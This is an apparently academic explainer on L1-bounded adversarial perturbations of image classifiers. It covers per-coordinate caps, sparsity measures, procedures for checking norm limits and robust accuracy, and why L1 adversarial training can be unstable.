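When the cap c on the change to each coordinate is 1, the constraint is the ordinary L1 limit. The other caps tested were 64/255, 32/255, 16/255, 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255. A tighter cap forces the attacker to spread the budget over more coordinates. Using a full L1 budget of 4 takes at least 64 coordinates under a cap of 16/255 and at least 510 under a cap of 2/255.

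They used the same three attacks, six undefended models and budgets as in their comparison of uncapped attacks. The capped versions changed only the projection, which treats the cap as a narrower valid range. For each attack and model, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. For example, L1-APGD succeeded on 96.04% of images against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without a cap and on 92.65% with a cap of 16/255. This cap meets the threshold because it keeps 96.5% of the uncapped rate.

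| Data set and model | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 2/255 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |

With these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success across the 18 combinations. The typical size of the largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective support nearly tripled. In six of the twelve CIFAR combinations, the cap was 8/255 or lower, so the perturbations satisfied the usual L-infinity limit as well as the L1 limit.

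The median cap is 8/255 whether the attacks have to keep 90% or 95% of their success, but it rises to 32/255 if they have to keep 99%. When Shirian and colleagues halved the budget, ten of the combinations needed a looser cap and the other eight needed the same one. They suggest that a larger budget gives an attack more room to spread its changes, though they didn't test this explanation.

### Ruling out other explanations

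A capped perturbation could look less concentrated only because it is smaller overall. Shirian and colleagues therefore measured the L1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. The uncapped attacks succeeded on at least 96.9% of these images, and their perturbations were much more concentrated than the capped ones. The table gives medians for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

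| Data set and attack | Largest change, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1-APGD | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.126 | 0.285 | 55 | 38 |
| ImageNet, L1-APGD | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.031 | 0.154 | 981 | 502 |

Even the capped perturbations barely changed most of the image. On CIFAR-10, an effective support of 90 is 3% of the coordinates, and 5% of the coordinates accounted for nearly 99% of the typical capped L1-APGD perturbation.

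The caps could also have seemed to have little effect because the uncapped attacks were weak. To test this on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Shirian and colleagues ran L1-APGD five times instead of once and FMN for 500 steps instead of 100. L1-APGD's success rate rose from 95.58% to 98.08% without a cap and from 91.81% to 93.94% with a cap of 16/255. Its capped success rate was still 95.8% of its uncapped rate, and for FMN the ratio was 96.3%.

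An attack has to apply the cap while it searches, because clipping the large changes at the end leaves part of the budget unused. With a cap of 16/255, L1-APGD succeeded on about 92% of images when it applied the cap throughout, but on only 47% when it clipped afterwards. FMN's success rates were about 92% and 4%, respectively. FMN's perturbations are barely large enough to cause an error, so clipping almost any part of one is likely to restore the correct label.

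The caps also reduced visual distortion as measured by LPIPS, a distance between images computed from a neural network's internal features. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the median LPIPS distance fell by 68% for L1-APGD, 38% for FMN and 26% for SLIDE. The capped and uncapped perturbations were not matched in L1 norm, so smaller perturbations may explain part of the drop.

### Why a tighter cap sometimes seemed to help

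A tighter cap can't help an ideal attacker, because every perturbation that satisfies it also satisfies a looser cap. But real attacks search for a limited time, and a cap can help them by changing the shape of the set they search. On ViT-B/16, a cap of 32/255 raised L1-APGD's success rate from 63.50% to 78.75%, because the uncapped search had missed many allowed perturbations that would have succeeded.

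The uncapped rate is a weak baseline, so comparing against it overstates how well the cap of 4/255 works. L1-APGD's success rate under that cap was 106% of the uncapped rate, but only 85% of the best rate on this model. The best rate came under a cap of 32/255, so the finding that this cap is loose enough still holds here.

More runs narrowed a similar gap on ResNet-50. In a test on 700 ImageNet images, one run of L1-APGD succeeded on 88.71% without a cap and 92.71% with a cap of 64/255. After five runs, the rates were 92.43% and 94.43%. The capped attack still succeeded on 18 images where the uncapped attack failed, and the reverse happened on four. The five uncapped runs had therefore missed successful perturbations for those 18 images.

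### Models trained to resist attacks

Shirian and colleagues repeated the test with L1-APGD and SLIDE on four adversarially trained models, using the same budgets. The table gives the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of each attack's success. "None" means that the attack kept less than 95% of its success under every cap they tested.

| Data set and model | Norms used in training | L1-APGD | SLIDE |
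|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | None | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | None | 4/255 |

L1-APGD relied on large changes most when it attacked the models trained with L-infinity perturbations. This is probably because these models had learned to resist small changes to all coordinates at once, so large changes to a few coordinates worked better.

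SLIDE's cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet model is weak evidence against this explanation. Without a cap, SLIDE succeeded on only 44 of the 731 images (6.02%), while L1-APGD succeeded on 20.79%. SLIDE had probably missed many of the concentrated perturbations that L1-APGD found, so the cap had fewer of them to rule out. The capped and uncapped versions of SLIDE also used different projections, which makes its results harder to interpret on every model.

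An attack can gain by spreading its changes unevenly, even when a cap forces it to spread them. Shirian and Vadaei attacked ten robust models with a mean-L1 budget of 4/255 and per-coordinate caps that varied around 12/255, so an attack had to change roughly a third of the coordinates or more to use the whole budget. Three standard attacks, adapted to these limits, put about 11% of the total change in the tenth of the image where the model was most sensitive, hardly more than the 10% an even spread would put there. When Shirian and Vadaei rewarded an attack for changing sensitive areas, the share rose to between 19% and 30%, and the attack beat the best standard one by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. In a separate comparison, an adapted version of L1-APGD was stronger than this attack.

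### Norms between L1 and L2

If a smaller p always made perturbations sparser, they would be sparsest at p = 1. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine network architectures and four image data sets. For each combination, they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its normal value, so that the attacks they compared were equally effective.

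One of their two measures of sparsity, the Hoyer measure, is a rescaled form of effective support:

(√d − √S) / (√d − 1)

The Hoyer sparsity measure equals 1 if a perturbation changes only one coordinate and 0 if it changes all of them by the same amount. For a CIFAR-10 image, an effective support of 37 gives 0.91 and an effective support of 90 gives 0.84. Another measure of concentration is the Gini index, which is better known as a measure of income inequality.

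Sparsity generally increased as p fell from 2, but both measures had a peak near p = 1.3. Perturbations became smoother as p rose, meaning neighbouring pixels changed by more similar amounts, but smoothness levelled off at about p = 1.4. Duhme and colleagues found the best balance of sparsity and smoothness between 1.3 and 1.5.

The peak is weak evidence about the norms, because the attack algorithm also changed with p. Duhme and colleagues used L1-APGD at p = 1 and an adaptive Frank–Wolfe method at larger values. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, which works only for p > 1. At p = 1.01, where the limit is almost the same as at p = 1, the Frank–Wolfe method changed fewer pixels than L1-APGD on most models. Duhme and colleagues think this difference between the algorithms is the main reason sparsity did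 not keep rising as p approached 1.

When Duhme and colleagues trained the models on perturbations with p between 1 and 2, successful attacks near p = 1 had to change almost every pixel. This is compatible with L1-APGD needing large changes on the XCiT models, because Shirian and colleagues kept the budget fixed, whereas Duhme and colleagues raised it until accuracy fell far enough. A larger budget allows changes to more pixels, and a count of changed pixels includes even tiny ones.

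### Are L1 attacks sparse?

The perturbations that standard L1 attacks find are usually sparse, but the L1 limit doesn't guarantee sparsity. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which L1-AutoAttack found successful non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE had missed. They argue that research on sparse perturbations should limit the L0 count instead.

Concentration also depends on the search method. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, SLIDE's uncapped perturbations had more than twice the effective support of L1-APGD's. SLIDE is usually set to change 1% of the coordinates at each step, which is about 1,500 on ImageNet. Anyone who calls an L1 attack sparse should therefore report the effective support or the largest change along with the L1 norm.

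Assuming that all L1 perturbations are about equally sparse can also weaken a defence. Croce and Hein found that networks trained against a standard L1 version of PGD could appear robust during training but still fail against other L1 attacks. They suspect that this attack produces perturbations of nearly the same sparsity, so the network never learns to resist sparser or denser ones within the L1 ball. Training with L1-APGD, which varies the number of coordinates it changes, produced a network that stayed robust under much stronger attacks.

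## How to check the limit across a data set

To check that an attack stayed within an L1 limit of ε, an evaluator calculates the L1 norm of the change to each data point and compares the largest norm with ε. If the largest is within the limit, so are all the others. When calculating the model's robust accuracy, the evaluator can't count an altered input as a successful attack if the change to it exceeds the limit.

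### The procedure

The check needs the original inputs and the altered ones, in the same order and on the same scale.

1. Subtract each original from its altered version to get the perturbation.
2. Add up the absolute values of the perturbation's coordinates, separately for each data point.
3. Find the largest of these sums.
4. Compare it with ε plus a small tolerance for rounding errors.
5. Confirm that every coordinate of every altered input lies in the valid range and that none is undefined.

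In pseudocode, with a valid range from 0 to 1:

```
largest = 0
for each data point i:
    for each coordinate j:
        stop with an error unless 0 ≤ altered[i][j] ≤ 1
    norm = sum over j of |altered[i][j] − original[i][j]|
    largest = max(largest, norm)
passed = (largest ≤ ε + tolerance)
```

Testing whether the largest norm is at most ε is the same as testing whether every norm is, because the largest is one of them and no other norm exceeds it.

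Undefined values come from calculations such as 0 divided by 0. Every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with an undefined value is false, so the range test in the pseudocode catches them, but a test for values below 0 or above 1 would miss them. A network usually turns an undefined input into undefined scores, and the program may then assign an arbitrary label and record an error that the attack did not cause.

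The check needs a tolerance because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual single-precision format, numbers near 12 are about a millionth apart, so a perturbation meant to have a norm of exactly 12 may come out at 12.000002. A tolerance of 0.001 comfortably covers such errors and adds less than 0.01% to the limit. The evaluator should choose the tolerance before the test and report it with the result.

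### An example with one violation

Suppose an attack with ε = 12 alters four images, and the model mislabels all of them. The perturbations have L1 norms of 11.8, 12.0, 3.1 and 14.6. Their mean is about 10.4, so the attack would pass a check on the average. But the largest norm, 14.6, is above 12, so the attack broke the limit on the fourth image.

The fourth image doesn't count as a success, but it stays in the data set. The evaluator can project its perturbation onto the allowed set, which brings the norm down to 12 or less, and run the model on the result. If the model still mislabels the image, the projected version counts as a success and the attack success rate is 100%. Otherwise, the rate is 75%.

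A correct label after projection is only weak evidence that the model is robust at that point, because projecting or clipping a finished perturbation doesn't search for an error. Running the attack again with projection at every step is a fairer test.

Shirian and colleagues counted a changed label as a success only if the perturbation satisfied every constraint, and their program verified this before adding up the successes. It also checked that no result was missing or duplicated and that each run had used the right set of images. If the images were out of order, altered images would be paired with the wrong originals, which usually gives norms far above 12.

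### What AutoAttack checks

AutoAttack's code measures the perturbations at the end of an evaluation. For L1, it subtracts the original images from the altered ones, takes absolute values and sums them separately for each image. It then logs the largest sum to five decimal places, along with the number of undefined values and the largest and smallest pixel values.

AutoAttack logs the largest norm but doesn't compare it with ε, so the evaluator must. Its main loop doesn't check norms either. It counts a success whenever the predicted label is wrong and relies on each attack to stay within the limit. If the logged maximum is clearly above ε, the reported robust accuracy may be too low.

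AutoAttack starts with a copy of the original images and replaces an image only after a successful attack. Images that withstood every attack therefore have a perturbation norm of zero, so the logged maximum covers only the perturbations that lowered the score. In the log of one L-infinity run on CIFAR-10, the largest change is 0.03137 (the usual budget of 8/255, to five decimal places), no values are undefined, and the pixel values run from 0 to 1.

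Minimum-norm attacks such as FAB need a separate check because the smallest perturbation they find may still exceed ε. AutoAttack's version of FAB measures each perturbation and rejects any that exceed ε. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, lists L1 among the norms its version of FAB supports, but its code measures perturbations only in L-infinity and L2. Under L1, the program has no norm to compare with ε and stops with an error. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a report of this bug.

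Without the comparison, the program would run but would count every mislabelled image as a success, however large the change. Users also have to set the budget themselves, because the default is 8/255 for every norm, which under L1 allows a total change of only 0.03 across the whole image.

### Common errors

Several mistakes give the wrong norm even when the perturbation is correct. The table shows the norm each mistake gives for a CIFAR-10 perturbation with a true L1 norm of 12.

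| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding up a whole batch of 250 such images | 3,000 |
| Taking the mean over the 3,072 coordinates instead of the sum | 0.0039 |
| Measuring after normalisation, with a standard deviation of 0.25 | 48 |
| Measuring on the 0-to-255 scale | 3,060 |

A mistake that makes the result far too large is easy to notice. Taking the mean over coordinates is more dangerous because the mean can never exceed 1, so every possible perturbation passes a limit of 12.

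The same mistakes are more serious inside the attack. If the projection sums the L1 norm over a batch of 250 images, the images share a budget of 12, an average of 0.048 each. The attack is then far too weak, and the model looks robust. A budget of 3,060 on the 0-to-1 scale makes the attack too strong, because it lets the attacker replace almost any CIFAR-10 image with any other.

Many image models normalise their input by subtracting the average brightness from each coordinate and dividing by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, every change becomes four times as large, so a limit of 12 on the normalised values allows a change of only 3 on the original scale. The standard deviation usually differs between red, green and blue, so no single factor converts the norm on one scale to the norm on the other. Shirian and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the normalisation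 inside the classifier, so their attacks and checks both used values from 0 to 1.

Saving an altered image as an 8-bit file rounds each coordinate to one of 256 levels spaced 1/255 apart, which can move the coordinate by up to 1/510. If the attack changed all 3,072 coordinates, rounding can increase the norm by as much as about 6, from 12 to 18. Much smaller rounding errors can also push the norm over the limit. For example, changing every coordinate by 1/256 gives a norm of exactly 12, but rounding makes each change 1/255 and raises the norm to about 12.05.

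Rounding matters less for sparse perturbations if the original was an 8-bit image, because the unchanged coordinates are already at one of the 256 levels. If the attack changed 90 coordinates, rounding adds at most 0.18 to the norm. Rounding each changed coordinate towards its original value never increases the norm, though it may undo the model's error. Either way, the evaluator should reload the saved files, repeat the check and run the model on those files.

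Subtracting 8-bit values directly can also give the wrong result. Many programs store them in a format with no negative numbers, so 3 − 5 gives 254 instead of −2.

### A budget with two readings

An unclear budget can change what a published result appears to show. In 2021, Madaan and colleagues reported 55.0% accuracy under L1 attacks for a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. According to Croce and Hein, the paper gives a budget of 2000/255, or about 7.84, but Madaan and colleagues told them that the 55.0% corresponds to ε = 12.

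The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about whether the original test was stronger than L1-AutoAttack. L1-AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 60.6% at ε = 8 and 51.9% at ε = 12. If the 55.0% had applied to a budget of 7.84, the original test would have been stronger, because L1-AutoAttack left accuracy 5.6 percentage points higher even with a slightly larger budget. At ε = 12, the original test was weaker, leaving accuracy 3.1 points higher than L1-AutoAttack did.

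### From valid perturbations to robust accuracy

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if every attack fails on it, so the evaluator has to combine the results image by image. Suppose a model correctly labels all four images in a data set before any attack. One attack succeeds on the first and second images, and another succeeds on the second and third. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but the fourth image is the only one on which both fail, so robust accuracy is at most 25%.

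In Croce and Hein's tests, the k-winners-take-all model's accuracy was 27.2% after ten runs of L1-APGD and 20.2% after the L1 Square Attack, but only 16.9% after L1-AutoAttack.

AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on the images the model still labels correctly after the earlier ones. In the L-infinity run described above, the model labelled 9,327 of 10,000 images correctly before any attack. The first attack reduced this to 7,390 and the second to 7,108. The third reduced it to 7,107 and the fourth found no more errors, though together these two took 83% of the 23.5 hours. On the k-winners-take-all model, by contrast, the final attack was essential.

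Strong attacks are slow, so many evaluations use only 1,000 images. The result should therefore come with the sample size and a confidence interval. Shirian and colleagues use the 95% Wilson interval, which for a measured share p of n images is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 76 of 1,000 images withstand every attack, the measured robust accuracy is 7.6%, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 6.1% to 9.4%. With the same share of 10,000 images, it would run from about 7.1% to 8.1%. The Wilson interval also works when no image withstands the attacks. For 0 out of 1,000, it runs from 0 to 0.38%, whereas the simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) gives an interval of zero width.

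The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of images. It doesn't account for successful perturbations that the attacks missed, which can make a much bigger difference.

### How weak attacks inflate the result

Croce and Hein compared L1 accuracies from earlier papers with their own results for L1-AutoAttack, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ε = 12. The comparison covered models by Madaan and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Xu and Yang, as well as two by Maini, Wong and Kolter, trained with methods called AVG and MSD.

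| Model | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 81.18% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.63% | 7.6% |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.9% |

The model by Xu and Yang is the clearest case. The choice of images can't explain its fall from 59.63% to 7.6%, because the interval around 7.6% ends at 9.4%. The drop for Kim and colleagues' model is larger, but Croce and Hein couldn't obtain the original and had to retrain it with the published code. For the model by Madaan and colleagues, the interval around 51.9% runs from 48.8% to 55.0%, so a different choice of images could explain the gap.

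Croce and Hein's other tests of Xu and Yang's model used the same images and budget, so they show how much the result depends on the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8% |
| L1-ZO-ADMM, which uses only the model's outputs | 66.0% |
| Pointwise Attack | 57.0% |
| L1 Square Attack | 32.0% |
| EAD | 20.1% |
| SLIDE | 18.2% |
| L1-APGD | 10.9% |
| L1-AutoAttack | 7.6% |
| Five rival attacks combined, with more computation | 6.9% |

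The reported 59.63% is among the results of the weakest attacks. Even 7.6% was slightly too high, because the five rival attacks together found more errors than L1-AutoAttack did.

A large share of the images that withstand one strong attack can still be vulnerable to others. Shirian and colleagues ran L1-AutoAttack, a set of attacks, on 1,000 images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network had labelled correctly. With a budget of 4, it succeeded on 98.5% of them, compared with 96.2% for L1-APGD alone and 95.7% for FMN. L1-APGD alone left 38 images correctly classified, and the full set of attacks left 15.

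A standard set of attacks prevents the worst overestimates, but it may not be enough for a new kind of defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers designed and tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so they advise evaluators to ask why a defence might stop the standard attacks and to design new ones that get round it.

### Accuracy at every budget

Testing at a single value of ε gives one point on the curve of robust accuracy against ε. To draw the whole curve, the evaluator records dᵢ, the L1 norm of the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for data point i, with dᵢ = 0 if the model misclassifies the unperturbed input. The estimated robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of points with dᵢ > ε.

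The shape of the curve also helps check the attacks. At ε = 0, it must equal the model's ordinary accuracy. Turning a CIFAR-10 image completely grey changes each coordinate by at most 0.5, so the perturbation has an L1 norm of at most 1,536. With that budget, the attacker can make all the images identical, and the model can be right about only one of the ten classes. If the measured accuracy is still well above 10%, the attacks are failing.

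The curves of two models may cross, for example if the smallest successful perturbations for four images have norms of 2, 6, 14 and 30 on model A, and 13 for every image on model B.

| ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 100% |
| 12 | 50% | 100% |
| 13.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | 25% | 0% |

Model B is far better at the usual budget of 12 and far worse at 13.5. The area under each curve equals the average of the four norms, which is 13 for both models, so the average distance doesn't distinguish them.

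In July 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* reported such curves for 30 defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The researchers also recalculated AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

These shifts don't always mean that using the standard budget leads to the wrong choice of model. Under L-infinity, the researchers found only one pair of defences whose order reversed above the standard budget, so most rank changes probably happened at smaller budgets. As ε approaches zero, the ranking approaches a ranking by ordinary accuracy, which may place different models at the top.

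To rank defences without choosing a budget, the study divides the area under each model's curve by the area for an ideal model that matches the best defence on every image. For models A and B, the ideal model would have norms of 13, 13, 14 and 30, which average 17.5. Both models therefore score 13/17.5, or about 74%. The score depends on which models are in the comparison, and it does not show the sharp drop in model B's accuracy.

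For L1, ranking these CIFAR-10 defences by accuracy at the usual budget, ε = 12, gives largely the same order as ranking them by area score, so the accuracy ranking is a good guide to the whole curve. The six defences with the highest accuracy at ε = 12 also have the six highest area scores, in the same order. Some neighbouring defences further down swap places, but their accuracies at ε = 12 are within about half a percentage point of each other.

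The curves also depend on how long the attacks run. The study combined several minimum-norm attacks and capped them at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. For one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy at ε = 12 was 7.0% with 4,000 passes and 4.4% with 12,000. Under L1-AutoAttack, it was 5.3%. With 12,000 passes, the combined attacks matched or beat L1-AutoAttack on 20 of the 30 defences at the standard L1 limits.

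More computation can lower a curve but never raise it. The study therefore suggests testing a new defence with the smallest computing allowance first. If its curve is below that of an established defence tested with the largest allowance, the evaluator can reject the new defence without further attacks. But the established defence's curve is also an upper estimate, and a better attack could later lower it below the new defence's curve.

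All the attacks in the study use gradients, so its curves may overstate the robustness of defences such as k-winners-take-all. The researchers note that evaluators can add attacks that don't use gradients, because the method needs only the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

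## Whether robustness carries over between norms

Training a model to resist attacks in one norm gives it partial resistance in neighbouring norms, but very little carries over from L-infinity to L1. On CIFAR-10, models trained only against L-infinity attacks usually classify fewer than one in ten images correctly under L1 attacks with a limit of 12. Training against L1 attacks works far better but is less stable. Training against several norms at once gives somewhat lower accuracy in each norm than training against that norm alone.

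### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst allowed version of each training point:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [max over δᵢ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)]

For L1 training, each δᵢ has an L1 norm of at most ε and keeps xᵢ + δᵢ in the valid range. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the program approximates it by running a short attack on the current network for each batch of images, often with ten steps. It then updates the weights using the altered images and their original labels. Ten attack steps and one update take about eleven forward and backward passes per batch, compared with one in ordinary training.

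The network learns only from the perturbations that the attack finds, so its robustness depends on the norm used in training and on how well the attack searches.

### L1 accuracy by training norm

In 2021, Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 models with L1-AutoAttack at ε = 12. The table gives the results for one L-infinity model, one L2 model, three models trained against several norms and one L1 model.

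| Norms used in training | Accuracy under L1 attack |
|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4.9% |
| L2 | 26.9% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 46.5% to 51.9% |
| L1 | 60.3% |

The models differed in architecture and training data. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein removed most of these differences by training the same small network, a PreAct ResNet-18, in each norm. The last column gives the union accuracy, the share of images that the model gets right under the attacks in all three norms.

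| Training norm | No attack | L-infinity (8/255) | L2 (0.5) | L1 (12) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

L1 training protected against L2 attacks almost as well as L2 training did, but against L1 attacks, L2 training gave less than half the accuracy of L1 training. The budgets are probably one reason. A sparse perturbation at the L1 budget of 12 can have an L2 norm of about 3.5, seven times the L2 budget, so L2 training never includes it. Perturbations within the L2 budget have L1 norms of at most 27.7, little more than twice the L1 budget.

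L1 training also helps against attacks that limit the number of changed pixels (L0). On a larger network, accuracy under such an attack was 40.9% after L1 training, 13.2% after L2 training and 7.3% after L-infinity training.

Croce and Hein later raised L1 accuracy at ε = 12 to 70.2% by briefly retraining a much larger L-infinity model that had been trained on extra data. Recent results for small networks are lower. *S2O* (2026) reports 59.9% for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained against all three norms, with the L-infinity budget reduced to 2/255. In their 2026 tests, Shirian and colleagues still used the 2021 model with 60.3% as their L1-trained model.

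### A setting where no classifier can resist both

Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple classification problem in which resisting L1 attacks rules out resisting L-infinity attacks. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each data point has two kinds of coordinates:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- x₁, …, x_d each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

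Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time. Each of the other coordinates is only very weakly correlated with the label, but their sum has mean 300y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change x₀ from 1 to −1, which defeats the first classifier. Changing the other coordinates by a total of 2 would hardly affect their sum, which is about 300. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can't change the sign of x₀, but it can lower all 10,000 other coordinates by 0.06 each. This lowers their sum from about 300 to about −300, which defeats the second classifier.

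Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't help. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, at these budgets, any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, so none does better than one that always answers +1.

To see why, let the L-infinity attacker lower x₁, …, x_d by 2η on the points labelled +1. In the altered points, x₀ is distributed as in +1 points and the other coordinates as in −1 points. Now let the L1 attacker reverse the sign of x₀ on the points labelled −1. This produces the same distribution of altered points, but the correct label is now −1. Any label the classifier gives such a point is wrong in one of the two cases, so the two error rates add up to at least 1. Exchanging the labels gives the same result for the rest of the data.

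The theorem depends on the attackers' budgets. If the L1 budget is less than 1, the L1 attacker can't change the sign of x₀, and the classifier that uses only x₀ stays 95% accurate against both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh also describe another version of the problem in which a non-linear classifier can resist both. They say their distributions are much simpler than real data, but suspect that real models rely on superficial patterns with some of the same properties.

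On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found a much milder conflict between L-infinity and L1 robustness. With budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.84 for L1, separately trained models reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy under the attacks they had trained against. Without any conflict, a single model could reach up to 66.2% against both attacks, but the best one reached 61.1%. That model got 100% of the training images right, so it failed only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest it may have memorised training images because it failed to find features that resist both attacks.

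### What follows if a model resists both

Croce and Hein showed in 2019 that a classifier that resists both L1 and L-infinity attacks also has some resistance in every norm between them, including L2.

For any classifier, the guarantee covers every perturbation with an Lp norm below

(ε∞ᵖ + (ε₁ − ε∞)ᵖ / (d − 1)ᵖ⁻¹)^(1/p)

The two terms come from the one large change and the many small ones in the smallest perturbation that reaches both limits.

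Linear classifiers have a larger guarantee. The points to which a linear classifier gives one label all lie on the same side of a flat boundary. If both balls lie on that side, so does every straight line between them, and therefore so does their convex hull. The hull contains every perturbation with an Lp norm below

ε₁ / (k + t^q)^(1/q)

Here k and t are the whole and fractional parts of ε₁/ε∞, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, ε₁/ε∞ = 12 ÷ (8/255) = 382.5, so k = 382 and t = 0.5. For L2, q is also 2, and the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.614. (Croce and Hein's fine-tuning paper prints 0.6178.)

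The same formula follows from the dual-norm limits on a linear classifier's weights. If the score at a data point is 1, the boundary is closest when the weights are as concentrated as those limits allow. Then 382 weights have an absolute value of 1/12, one has half that, and the rest are zero.

| Norm | Radius for any classifier | Radius for a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
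| p = 2 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| p = 3 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

For a neural network, the larger radius holds at a data point only if one of the network's linear regions contains both balls, which is rare for ordinary networks at these budgets. In experiments, however, networks behave more like linear classifiers than you would expect from the smaller radius.

Croce and Hein trained the same architecture with several pairs of L∞ and L1 budgets, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The hull radius for L2 was about 0.62 for every pair, while the L2 radius guaranteed for any classifier ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The trained networks had similar L2 robustness, as the hull formula predicts.

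Tramèr and Boneh tested the hull more directly, with an attacker who could add a scaled-down L1 perturbation to a scaled-down L-infinity one. The hull consists of these mixtures, so mixing would gain the attacker nothing against a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, mixing lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts, which the hull result doesn't cover, lowered another model's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

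### Why L1 training is unstable

Adversarial training sometimes produces a network that resists the training attack but not other attacks within the same limit. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, a familiar problem in L-infinity training with single-step attacks. In one CIFAR-100 experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), it began late in training, after the program had saved the version of the network that did best on validation images.

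Under L1, Croce and Hein saw catastrophic overfitting even with multi-step attacks. They cite Maini and colleagues, whose L1 training with PGD produced a CIFAR-10 model with less than 8% robust accuracy at ε = 12, and Liu and colleagues, whose model had less than half the robust accuracy under the B&B attack that it had under PGD. Both teams got better L1 results by training against several norms.

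*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to attack steps that change only the coordinates with the largest gradients. The network learns to resist sparse perturbations but stays vulnerable to denser ones. This explanation is close to Croce and Hein's suspicion that the training perturbations are too similar in sparsity.

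Training can also hide a weakness from gradient-based attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained against L-infinity attacks on MNIST had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3 can't raise them past the threshold. An L1 attack can, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so gradient-based attacks don't find this change. Networks trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together learned the same thresholding. They seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced their accuracy to about 50%.

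### More stable L1 training

To fix this, Croce and Hein trained with L1-APGD, starting it at 5% of the coordinates, or about 154, instead of the usual 20%. The resulting model had 60.3% accuracy, and five other attacks together lowered this only to 59.7%, so its robustness was not limited to the training attack. They think the small difference reflects slight overfitting to L1-APGD.

Jiang and colleagues' method, Fast-EG-l1, needs only one attack step. It moves every coordinate in proportion to its gradient g, which gives a denser perturbation, and then projects the result onto an L1 ball:

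δ ← projection of (δ + √ε · g/‖g‖₂) onto the L1 ball of radius 2ε

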